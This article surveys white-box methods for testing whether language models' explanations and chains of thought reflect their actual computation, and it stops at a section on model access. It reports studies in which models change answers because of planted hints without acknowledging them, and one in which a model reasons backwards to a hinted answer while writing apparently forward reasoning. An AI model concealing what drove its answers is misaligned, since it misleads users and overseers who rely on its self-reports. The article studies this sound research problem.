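# Limits of white-box faithfulness metrics: model access, interpretability assumptions and matched controls

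## What white-box faithfulness metrics measure

A white-box faithfulness metric measures how well an explanation of a language model's output matches the computation that produced that output. It uses the model's weights, gradients, or intermediate values, whereas a black-box metric measures the same thing using only the input and output text. The model usually writes the explanation itself, either as a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, or as a *post hoc* self-explanation, which it writes afterwards when asked why it gave that answer.

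A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it used, even in simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model did part of the calculation with something like a lookup table, with an internal unit for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup. A reader with only the text would have had no reason to doubt this explanation, since the schoolbook method does give the right sum.

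### Faithful, plausible, correct

Most later work takes the terms *faithfulness* and *plausibility* from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper illustrates the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. The worst case may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

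People cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations make users better at their task does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats this kind of usefulness as a separate quality called utility.

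Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get a question wrong and still faithfully explain how it reached its answer. About 6.7% of the labels in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, are wrong. Young (2026) still used MMLU for a faithfulness test in *Lie to Me*, arguing that wrong labels distort accuracy figures but don't affect whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer.

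Researchers still dispute which differences between an explanation and the model's computation should count as unfaithful, but few would require an exact match. An explanation loses information because it approximates the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree. Barez and colleagues allow a chain of thought to omit internal operations, provided it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

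### The hint experiment

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers introduce one themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that names a different option, such as a sentence saying a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

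Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the test down formally. Let $x$ be the question, $h$ the hint, $L_h$ the option it names, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer without the hint, with $\hat{y} \neq L_h$. With the hint in place the model writes a chain of thought $c_h$ and gives the answer $\hat{y}_h$. On the items where $\hat{y}_h = L_h$,

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_h \text{ contains the content of } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

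and the model's score is the average of $\mathcal{F}$ over those items. A model that samples its words at random can also change its answer by luck. Some evaluators therefore switch the randomness off, and others compare against how often the model picks option B with no hint at all.

Turpin and colleagues brought the design to wide attention in 2023. In one version, they arranged the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, then posed a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

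Models trained to reason at length still often fail to acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when a hint swayed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In October 2026, Dhoot, Hao and Roe reported in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that all eleven models they tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the option named by a simple hint more often than they did without it. The models often didn't disclose the hint, though the rate of concealment varied widely.

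These percentages deserve some caution because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases the search had missed raised the figure to 82.6%. A single stricter judge, which looked for signs that the hint had served as a reason and not just a passing mention, gave 69.7%. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with someone, the panel method and the strict judge disagreed on 885 cases, and in 883 of them only the panel method found an acknowledgement. So a comparison of Chen and colleagues' 39% with another study's figure is at least partly a comparison of how the two studies judged acknowledgement.

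Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found the effect in prompts without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions whose answers must differ, such as whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 tries, reasoning sensibly about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 tries, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 4,834 such pairs, the rate of this behaviour ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are much lower than the rates at which models fail to mention a planted hint, but the criteria were also deliberately strict.

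### Two readings of a silent transcript

Suppose the hint changed the answer and the explanation does not mention it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes two accounts that fit this transcript equally well. In one, the computation that produced the explanation never used the hint, and the model built a case for B from the question and the answer alone. In the other, the hint did shape the explanation, by influencing which facts came up or which way a doubtful step went, but the text never mentions it. Reading more transcripts will not distinguish these accounts, because both predict an explanation that omits the hint.

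The relevant question depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. A chain of thought comes first, and the model reads its own text as it generates, so the hint can affect the answer through the reasoning. A post hoc explanation comes after the answer, so the open question is whether the computation that produces the explanation uses the hint at all.

There is decent evidence that the second account is sometimes true of chains of thought. Zaman and Srivastava separated the part of a hint's influence that passes through the chain of thought from the part that bypasses it, and found that chains that never mention the hint can still carry some of its effect. They also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from the small model gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the hint was close to 90%. This suggests that the first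 chain, which didn't mention the hint, left out something the model could readily have said. Results differed for other hints. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, extra samples barely raised this chance.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's internals provided more direct evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a multi-step derivation that arrived at 4. An analysis of the internals showed that the model had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4, although the written derivation looked like forward reasoning. The earlier addition example looks more like the first account, because the model gave a textbook description instead of the method it used, although an omission there proves no more than an omission anywhere else.

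Hint tests and reordered answer options catch many failures without access to the model's internals. But Barez and colleagues list white-box methods as the only way to detect a shortcut hidden by a coherent, error-free chain of thought.

### What happens between prompt and answer

The models in question are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total at each token's position is called the *residual stream*.

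Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at one token weighs up that token and everything before it, and writes a mixture of what it finds. Feed-forward blocks then process each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ updates the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ at position $i$ like this:

$$\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x}_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(\mathbf{X}_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{l} = \mathbf{x}_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{mid}}),$$

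where $\mathbf{X}_{\le i}$ stands for the vectors at all positions up to $i$. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token. It appends that token to the text and runs again.

In the hint experiment, the letter B enters the model at the hint's position. It can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information about it, perhaps in several hops, to the position where the model writes the answer. Similarly, it can affect the explanation only if that information reaches the positions where the model writes the explanation. Looking inside the model could therefore in principle decide between the two accounts by showing whether information about the hint reaches those positions and changes the explanation.

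An *activation* is any number or vector the model computes on a particular input, such as the residual-stream vector at the last token of a hinted question. Unlike the weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

The least invasive way to study activations is to read them. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to recover a property, such as whether the hint named B or C. Arcuschin and colleagues used probes on their paired questions and found that the model's lean towards yes or no was partly present in the activations before it had written any reasoning.

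Other methods alter the computation. *Ablation* removes the information a component carries, often by replacing its output with zero or with an average over many prompts. A researcher might ablate one attention head and see whether the answer still moves to B. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. To test a head in the hint experiment, a researcher runs the model with a hint for B, runs it again with a hint for C, then repeats the first run with that head's output copied in from the second. If the answer shifts towards C, the head seems to carry the hinted letter.

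*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains how researchers repeat this procedure over many components to look for a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. A circuit for hint-following might consist of a few heads that pick up the hinted letter and a few later heads that copy it to the answer.

Single activations are often hard to interpret, so many researchers first express them in terms of a *sparse dictionary*, a learned set of features of which only a few are active at a time. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the two common kinds: sparse autoencoders, which map activations to interpretable features, and transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input. The "something near 36" unit in the addition example is one such feature.

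### What looking inside costs

To use white-box faithfulness metrics, an evaluator must have access to the model's internals, accept assumptions about what those internals mean, and build controls that rule out false conclusions.

The most obvious limit is model access. Young reached all 12 models through a commercial interface that returns only text, which is enough for a hint experiment but not for patching activations. An outsider with the necessary hardware can download and run many of the models Young tested, but not GPT-5.5.

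The interpretability assumptions are easier to overlook. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model's reasoning only if the model uses the information the probe detects. A dictionary feature is informative only to the extent that its label is accurate and it fits the original activation closely. Ablation relies on the assumption that a damaged model's behavior is informative about the intact model. Even when these assumptions hold, Sun cautions that a match between a chain of thought and selected internal signals may cover only part of the computation.

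Controls matter because an internal measurement can look favourable for reasons that have nothing to do with the hint. Eftekharizadeh puts the gaps in one line: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The hint's letter may sit in the activations without affecting anything. A head may matter because the model needs it to write fluent English at all. A patched activation may move the output simply because it is foreign. Each of these is a *nuisance factor*, something other than the variable under test that could produce the same score, and the remedy is a *matched control*, a comparison that shares the nuisance factors but lacks the variable. For the patching example, one could copy in the same head's output from a run in which a neutral sentence of equal length replaces the hint. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the shift from the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ the shift from its control,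 then

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

A large $\Delta(I_C)$ with a specificity near zero means that the neutral sentence moved the answer about as far as the hint did.

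## How the main metrics work and how to choose among them

Researchers use at least five quite different white-box designs to measure faithfulness, and a high score means something different in each. An explanation can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the answer, such as a hint, or because it cites something that had no influence. Some designs can detect only one of these failures, so the choice depends largely on which one the evaluator is worried about.

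### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

An explanation that reflects the computation behind an answer should probably depend on the same parts of the prompt and on similar layers of the model as the answer does. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) introduces a metric based on this idea, Causal Faithfulness (CaF), which applies activation patching to post hoc explanations.

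An evaluator asks the model a question, records its answer, and has it explain that answer. The evaluator then edits a few words of the question so that a different answer becomes correct. For the question "What kind of parents make the happiest child?", Yeo and colleagues changed "parents" to "action". The new words must take up as many tokens as the old ones, because patching copies activations between matching positions.

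On the edited question, the model gives its original answer a lower probability. The evaluator repeats this run many times, each time restoring a single activation from the original run, and notes how much of the lost probability comes back. For the activation $h_i^l$ at token $i$ and layer $l$, the effect on an output $y$ is

$$C_i^l(y) = p(y \mid \text{edited question},\ h_i^l \text{ restored}) - p(y \mid \text{edited question}).$$

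Doing this for every layer, and for every token from the edit onwards, gives a grid of effects on the answer, $C_a$. Measuring the probability of the explanation instead, averaged over its tokens, gives another grid, $C_e$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

$$\text{CaF} = \frac{C_a \cdot C_e}{\lVert C_a \rVert \, \lVert C_e \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the same activations matter in the same proportions for both outputs, and 0 when the two patterns are unrelated. It can also be negative. It ignores the overall size of the effects, which is sensible here because restoring one activation may affect a one-word answer far more than a whole sentence.

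Patching results depend heavily on how the evaluator alters the question. Earlier patching work added random noise to the vectors of the chosen words. When Yeo and colleagues tried this on a task with two possible answers, the small model Gemma-2-2B gave both answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. Replacing the words instead moved the probability to the other answer. Restoring an activation after replacing words therefore shows more about which information the model used and less about how it recovers from damage.

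Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma 2 models on 100 examples from each of three tasks. Models with instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, generally scored higher than their base models. On commonsense questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.18 without tuning and 0.39 with it, while the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 without and 0.37 with. Yeo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes explanations more faithful, but the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

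These scores make it hard to tell whether a single explanation is faithful. For the question about parents, the 27-billion base model wrote clumsily that "loving couple best describes parents" and scored 0.70. The tuned version wrote a smooth sentence about a nurturing environment and scored 0.56. Nobody has proposed a cut-off that would classify one of these as faithful and the other as unfaithful. Closely related metrics can also disagree. CC-SHAP compares how much each input word matters to the answer and to the explanation, which it estimates from many altered prompts. On the commonsense questions, it gave the tuned 9-billion model 0.89 and the tuned 27-billion model 0.15, whereas Causal Faithfulness gave them 0.39 and 0.37.

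The score's main assumption is that an answer and an explanation that depend on the same places have the same reasons. It does not measure what the explanation says about those places. Suppose a hint makes a model choose B and also makes it write a persuasive case for B without mentioning the hint. Both outputs depend on the hint, so the score could be high. A high score would be evidence that the hint influenced the explanation, but it would not show that the explanation disclosed the hint.

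### Decoding hidden states and comparing them with the text

A metric that compares content has to translate activations into something a reader could check against the explanation. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, do this for individual concepts. An auxiliary language model first extracts the concepts $c_1, \dots, c_p$ that the explanation cites as important. The evaluator then computes an importance score $I(c_i)$ for each concept from a chosen set of activations. The faithfulness of explanation $e$ on input $x$ is the share of cited concepts with a positive score:

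$$F(x,e) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[I(c_i) > 0\right].$$

Two-step questions are the easiest example to follow. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model can first identify the director as Ingmar Bergman, then recall that Bergman was Swedish. An explanation of the answer "Sweden" normally names Bergman, so there is one concept to check and the score is 0 or 1.

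To check it, Bhan and colleagues use a technique called Patchscopes. They take the hidden state at the last token of the starting item, here *Persona*, and insert it into an unrelated prompt, "What is the following?" The model's reply serves as a description of the hidden state. They repeat this for several layers, because earlier research found that models usually work out the middle step fairly early at this position. If the name from the explanation appears in any of the descriptions, the explanation counts as faithful.

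In one of their examples, the question starts from the linguist Carol Chomsky, and the middle step is her husband, Noam Chomsky. The model got the final answer right, but its explanation gave another linguist, Morris Halle, as the middle step. The hidden state decoded to Noam Chomsky, so the explanation scored 0. Checking only the final answer would have missed this mismatch. The decoded name also shows the evaluator which name belonged in the explanation, which a patching score can't do.

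For classification tasks, where an explanation might cite several concepts, Bhan and colleagues use an intervention. They represent a concept, such as "financial markets", by the average activation on texts that contain it minus the average on texts that don't. They subtract this vector from the model's activations at increasing strength $\lambda$, and fit a straight line to the probability of the original answer:

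$$p_{\hat{y}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \lambda.$$

The importance score is the slope $\beta_1$ if it is significant at the 1% level, and zero otherwise. Anyone who reimplements this should check the sign. Removing a concept that supports the answer should lower the answer's probability and give a negative slope, but the printed faithfulness formula counts positive slopes.

When Gemma-2-27B answered two-step questions correctly, 68.8% of its explanations passed, compared with 60.2% when it answered incorrectly. For the smallest Gemma model, the pass rate was lower for correct answers (48.4%) than for incorrect ones (57.6%). In news classification, the middle-sized model had the highest pass rate for concepts cited in explanations of correct answers, at 96.0%, compared with 74.0% for the largest model.

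These percentages depend on the decoder finding a concept when, and only when, the model uses it. Even when the models answered two-step questions correctly, the decoder found the right middle step only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may often take shortcuts, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. That is plausible, but the decoder could also be missing names that the model did use, and then the score would count faithful explanations as unfaithful. A name may also be decodable without affecting the answer, in which case the score could count an unfaithful explanation as faithful. The classification version is less prone to this second error because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer.

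NeuroFaith also averages only over concepts that the explanation mentions, so it doesn't penalize omissions. An explanation that mentions one real influence and leaves out three others gets a perfect score. This makes the metric good for catching made-up reasons but poorly suited to finding out whether the model concealed a hint.

### Comparing traced circuits with the written steps

Long chains of thought are harder to evaluate because the order of the steps matters as well as their content. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of thought as a graph with one node per sentence. Its CIE-Scorer builds an "internal" graph from the model's circuits and an "external" graph that is supposed to represent the written reasoning, then measures how far apart they are.

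The internal graph comes from *circuit tracing*, which replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders and measures how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Tracing every token of a long chain takes too much memory, so Shen and colleagues select a few tokens per sentence. They first discard tokens the model was nearly certain to write. Then they swap each remaining token for an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and favour tokens whose replacement changes the sentence and what follows it. A small neural network converts each sentence's traced circuit into a vector, and these vectors are the nodes of the internal graph.

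For the external graph, the method computes each sentence's vector by averaging the hidden states of its tokens at layer 15 and passing the result through another small network. In both graphs, each sentence connects to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors.

The distance between the graphs, called the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, measures how badly they fit under the best available matching. A matching $\pi$ pairs sentences in one graph with sentences in the other, and it can split a sentence among several partners. A good matching pairs sentences with similar vectors, and where two sentences are linked in one graph, their partners are linked about as strongly in the other. If $x_i$ are the sentence vectors and $A_{ij}$ the link strengths, the distance is

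$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[ \alpha \left(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha) \left\lVert x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k \right\rVert^2 \right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the links count relative to the vectors. CIE-Scorer calls a chain unfaithful when the distance exceeds a threshold, which Shen and colleagues choose on a separate validation set.

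They tested it on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. One of the baselines was CRV, a circuit-based verification method that Zhao and colleagues designed to catch incorrect reasoning. CRV traces circuits over all tokens, summarises each graph with statistics such as its density and number of active features, and gives these to an ordinary classifier. Shen and colleagues retrained CRV to detect unfaithful chains. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, both in per cent.

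| Method | LogicQA accuracy | LogicQA F1 | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes to the chain | 57.5 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 60.7 |
| Paraphrasing the chain | 42.5 | 47.9 | 67.8 | 49.1 |
| Language model as judge | 52.9 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| CRV | out of memory | out of memory | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0 | 60.8 | 78.0 | 71.5 |

CIE-Scorer came first in every column, but its lead on LogicQA is smaller than the accuracy suggests. Wang, He and colleagues, who used the same benchmark for the readout method described later, counted 273 faithful chains out of 400 on LogicQA and 280 out of 389 on TruthfulQA. A detector that called every chain faithful would be right about 68% and 72% of the time, although it would do badly on F1. Shen and colleagues used chains from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their test may have had a different balance of faithful and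 unfaithful chains, and probably had only about 100 chains per dataset. With so few chains, chance could easily produce an F1 lead of 1.4 points over the language-model judge.

The distance also may not compare the model's computation with the text. Layer-15 hidden states are part of the computation and contain whatever the model is processing at that point, which could include a hint that the sentence never mentions. So CIE-Scorer compares two internal descriptions of the same run, and the text affects the distance only through the activations.

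The distance also depends on human labels. Shen and colleagues train the networks that produce the vectors to make the distance small for chains labeled "faithful" and large for the others. A large distance therefore means, at least in part, that a chain resembles those that people labeled unfaithful. Treating it as a direct measurement of mismatch assumes that the networks learned to detect a real difference between text and computation. They may instead have learned some other pattern that correlates with the labels.

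Some evidence suggests that the distance captures more than the labels. Shen and colleagues split the unfaithful chains into post hoc reasoning, which justifies an answer the model had already reached, and spurious chains, whose steps don't properly connect to the question or the answer. Post hoc reasoning correlated mainly with the vector part of the distance (0.58, against 0.22 for the link part), and spurious chains mainly with the link part (0.61, against 0.24 for the vector part). The networks were trained only on the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful", so they were not directly trained to produce this pattern. It would be more informative to train the same kind of detector on the layer-15 states alone, because if it did about as well, the circuits would be adding little.

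### Unlearning a reasoning step

Many black-box tests corrupt a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete the knowledge from the model. If an evaluator removes the line "metals conduct electricity" from a chain, the model can still use that fact to reach the same answer. The researchers therefore remove the knowledge from the model's weights.

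The model writes a chain of thought, and the evaluator splits it into sentences. For each sentence, the evaluator makes a fresh copy of the model and trains it to assign that sentence a lower probability, with a penalty for changing its other outputs. Tutek and colleagues update only one matrix in each feed-forward block, because earlier work found that models store factual knowledge there. They then have the altered model answer the original question without a chain of thought.

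Let $y$ be the original model's direct answer and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer after unlearning step $r_i$. The main score is

$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y^{(i)*} \neq y \text{ for at least one step } r_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A softer version, $\text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$, measures how much the probability of the original answer $y$ falls when the evaluator turns model $M$ into $M^{(i)*}$ by unlearning step $i$. Evaluators can use this score to rank the steps.

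A changed answer counts as evidence only if the unlearning removed the right thing and little else. Tutek and colleagues check the first part with a quantity they call efficacy, the relative drop in the step's probability $p(r_i)$, adjusted for length:

$$E^{(i)} = \frac{p_{M}(r_i) - p_{M^{(i)*}}(r_i)}{p_{M}(r_i)}.$$

For the second part, they ask the altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset and measure the share of answers that stay the same, which they call specificity. This differs from the specificity of an effect over its matched control. They also rerun MMLU to check whether the model has become worse in general.

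Unlearning had small side effects. For Llama 3 8B, 95.7% to 98.3% of the other answers stayed the same, depending on the dataset, and the MMLU score changed by only 0.1 points. The strength of the unlearning varied more. Mistral 7B's steps on science questions lost 72.1% of their probability on average, while Llama's steps on sports questions lost 20.8%. On the sports questions, the method is therefore more likely to miss a step that mattered.

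Even small side effects can add up, because one changed answer is enough for the whole chain to pass. Suppose unlearning any step has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, roughly the rate at which the other answers changed. If these accidents are independent, a five-step chain has a $1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%$ chance of passing by accident, and the chance is higher for longer chains. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. This share doesn't automatically grow with length, and it distinguishes a chain with one useful step from one in which every step matters. An evaluator should also leave out any step that only states the answer, since unlearning it could directly lower the answer's probability.

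An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes in the answer come from the intended unlearning.

Zaman and Srivastava point out that the method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, because the test looks at the direct answer. This excludes problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, which are arguably the ones where people rely on the chain most. Sun and colleagues note that the method also covers only knowledge that the chain states. It can show that a written step mattered, but it can't detect a step that the model used and left out of the chain.

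### Reading activations as the chain unfolds

The simplest white-box detector of unfaithful reasoning is a probe trained on labelled chains to separate faithful from unfaithful ones. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that directions in the middle and later layers encode faithfulness to some extent. Bhan and colleagues trained probes on verdicts from NeuroFaith and got F1 scores between 61.1% and 74.5%.

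An ordinary probe gives a number and no indication of where the reasoning went wrong. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, proposed VERITAS, which follows activations across the layers and through the text. It first translates them into words with a *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change to the residual stream there affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones. The lens reads a hidden state $h$ as

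$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\right),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last layer into scores for words. The result is a probability for every word in the vocabulary, a rough guide to what the state disposes the model to write.

Wang and colleagues save activations at the ends of sentences and clauses and divide every chain into five equal phases, so that short and long chains give the same grid of layers by phases. They then find questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. In each cell of the grid, they subtract the average unfaithful activation from the average faithful one and look for words, which they call anchors, whose lens directions point the same way as the difference. Pairing chains from the same question keeps the question's subject from dominating the comparison.

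A new chain gets features that measure how strongly its activations align with the anchors in each cell, which anchors they align with overall, and how steadily the alignment changes from cell to cell. A logistic regression, trained on labelled chains, combines these features $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability that the chain is faithful:

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top \mathbf{x}),$$

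where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A chain counts as faithful above 0.5.

The anchors give some idea of what the classifier uses. On one dataset, faithful chains aligned more strongly with words such as "text", "provided" and "assess". Their alignment with the anchors also peaked around layer 22 or 23, compared with layer 17 for unfaithful chains. On another dataset, faithful and unfaithful chains looked alike in the last layers for the first 30% of the chain and then separated. An evaluator could use this to decide which part of a chain to inspect, but it does not explain why the chain is unfaithful.

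Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faithful chains and accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3 4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. VERITAS did much better on BonaFide, a set of hint experiments (0.852 and 0.884), than on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621). These figures are for the best-scoring combination of features, so they are probably a little high. With Qwen3, a classifier trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and applied unchanged to another kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy, which means it lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

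A more serious problem is that the activations often come from a model that didn't write the chain. The chains in FaithCoT-Bench come from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those in BonaFide come from ten. Wang and colleagues feed the finished text to Qwen3 or Llama and save that model's activations. When a different model wrote the chain, these activations only show how Qwen3 or Llama processes the text, and can't be evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

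The high scores on BonaFide fit this reading. A chain there counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, which anyone can check in the text. Any model that processes the chain will naturally encode whether it contains that acknowledgement. VERITAS may still be a useful detector here, but it works more like a sophisticated text classifier than a white-box measurement. The assumption is much easier to defend when the evaluator replays each chain through the model that wrote it.

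### Choosing a design

The choice of metric depends partly on when the model writes its explanation. Both Yeo and colleagues and Bhan and colleagues tested explanations written after the answer, whereas the other designs test a chain of thought written before it. Adapting a metric from one setting to the other takes more than a change of prompt, because the metric is meant to check the explanation against the model's computation, and a chain of thought is part of that computation.

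The evaluator also has to decide which kind of failure matters. NeuroFaith and unlearning are best suited to checking whether an explanation cites reasons the model never used, because each tests individual claims from the explanation. Neither will find an influence that the explanation omits. The patching design is the best starting point among the five for finding such omissions, since the evaluator can edit the suspected influence and compare its effects on the answer and the explanation. A trained detector can also learn to flag omissions, but only if its training examples include them.

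CIE-Scorer and VERITAS are instead suited to screening many chains for ones that deserve a closer look. They produce a verdict on each chain without requiring the evaluator to guess what went wrong. But the verdict depends on what the labellers of the training examples considered unfaithful, and an evaluator without labelled chains from a similar model and task has little reason to trust it.

Some evaluators want to use a metric for training as well as measurement. Sun and colleagues trained three models to prefer chains of thought that scored well on one metric, then checked whether scores on other metrics improved. Training on the unlearning metric improved the text-based ones in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and in 23 of 25 on LogicQA. Training on one test that corrupts the chain improved another such test less often, in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA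 and 51 of 72 on LogicQA. This is a reason to prefer unlearning as a training target, although the gains were small. Training on a text-based metric raised the unlearning metric by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The results also show that switching metrics can change the conclusion. It is usually better to choose the metric that tests the claim in dispute, and to add another only if it relies on a different assumption. For example, CIE-Scorer and VERITAS could agree because they learned from the same labels, whereas agreement between a patching score and an unlearning test would be stronger evidence.

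| Design | Question it answers | Main assumption | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing patching effects (Yeo and colleagues) | Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words and layers? | Depending on the same places means having the same reasons. | For post hoc explanations, when an edit of equal length can change the answer, and especially when the evaluator suspects a particular hidden influence |
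| Decoding or erasing concepts (Bhan and colleagues) | Did the model use the concepts that the explanation names? | The decoder finds a concept when the model uses it, and only then; for erasure, the vector removes that concept and little else. | For made-up reasons, when the evaluator can say which concept to look for |
| CIE-Scorer (Shen and colleagues) | Do the traced circuits and the hidden states fit together as they do in chains labelled faithful? | Training on labels found a real mismatch between text and computation. | For screening many chains from a model that has transcoders and labelled examples |
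| Unlearning a step (Tutek and colleagues) | Does the answer depend on knowledge that a written step states? | Unlearning removed that knowledge and little else. | For testing particular steps, when the model gives the same answer without its chain of thought |
| Probes and readouts (Wang and colleagues) | Do the activations develop as they do in chains labelled faithful? | The labels are right, and the activations come from the model that wrote the chain. | For quick screening, and for finding which part of a chain to inspect |

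## Getting the access a metric needs

An evaluator may not be given the model access that their chosen metric needs. All five white-box designs need more than a model's text output, and some need much more than others.

### The levels of access

The table lists the levels of access from least to most. Someone who has one level usually has the earlier ones too.

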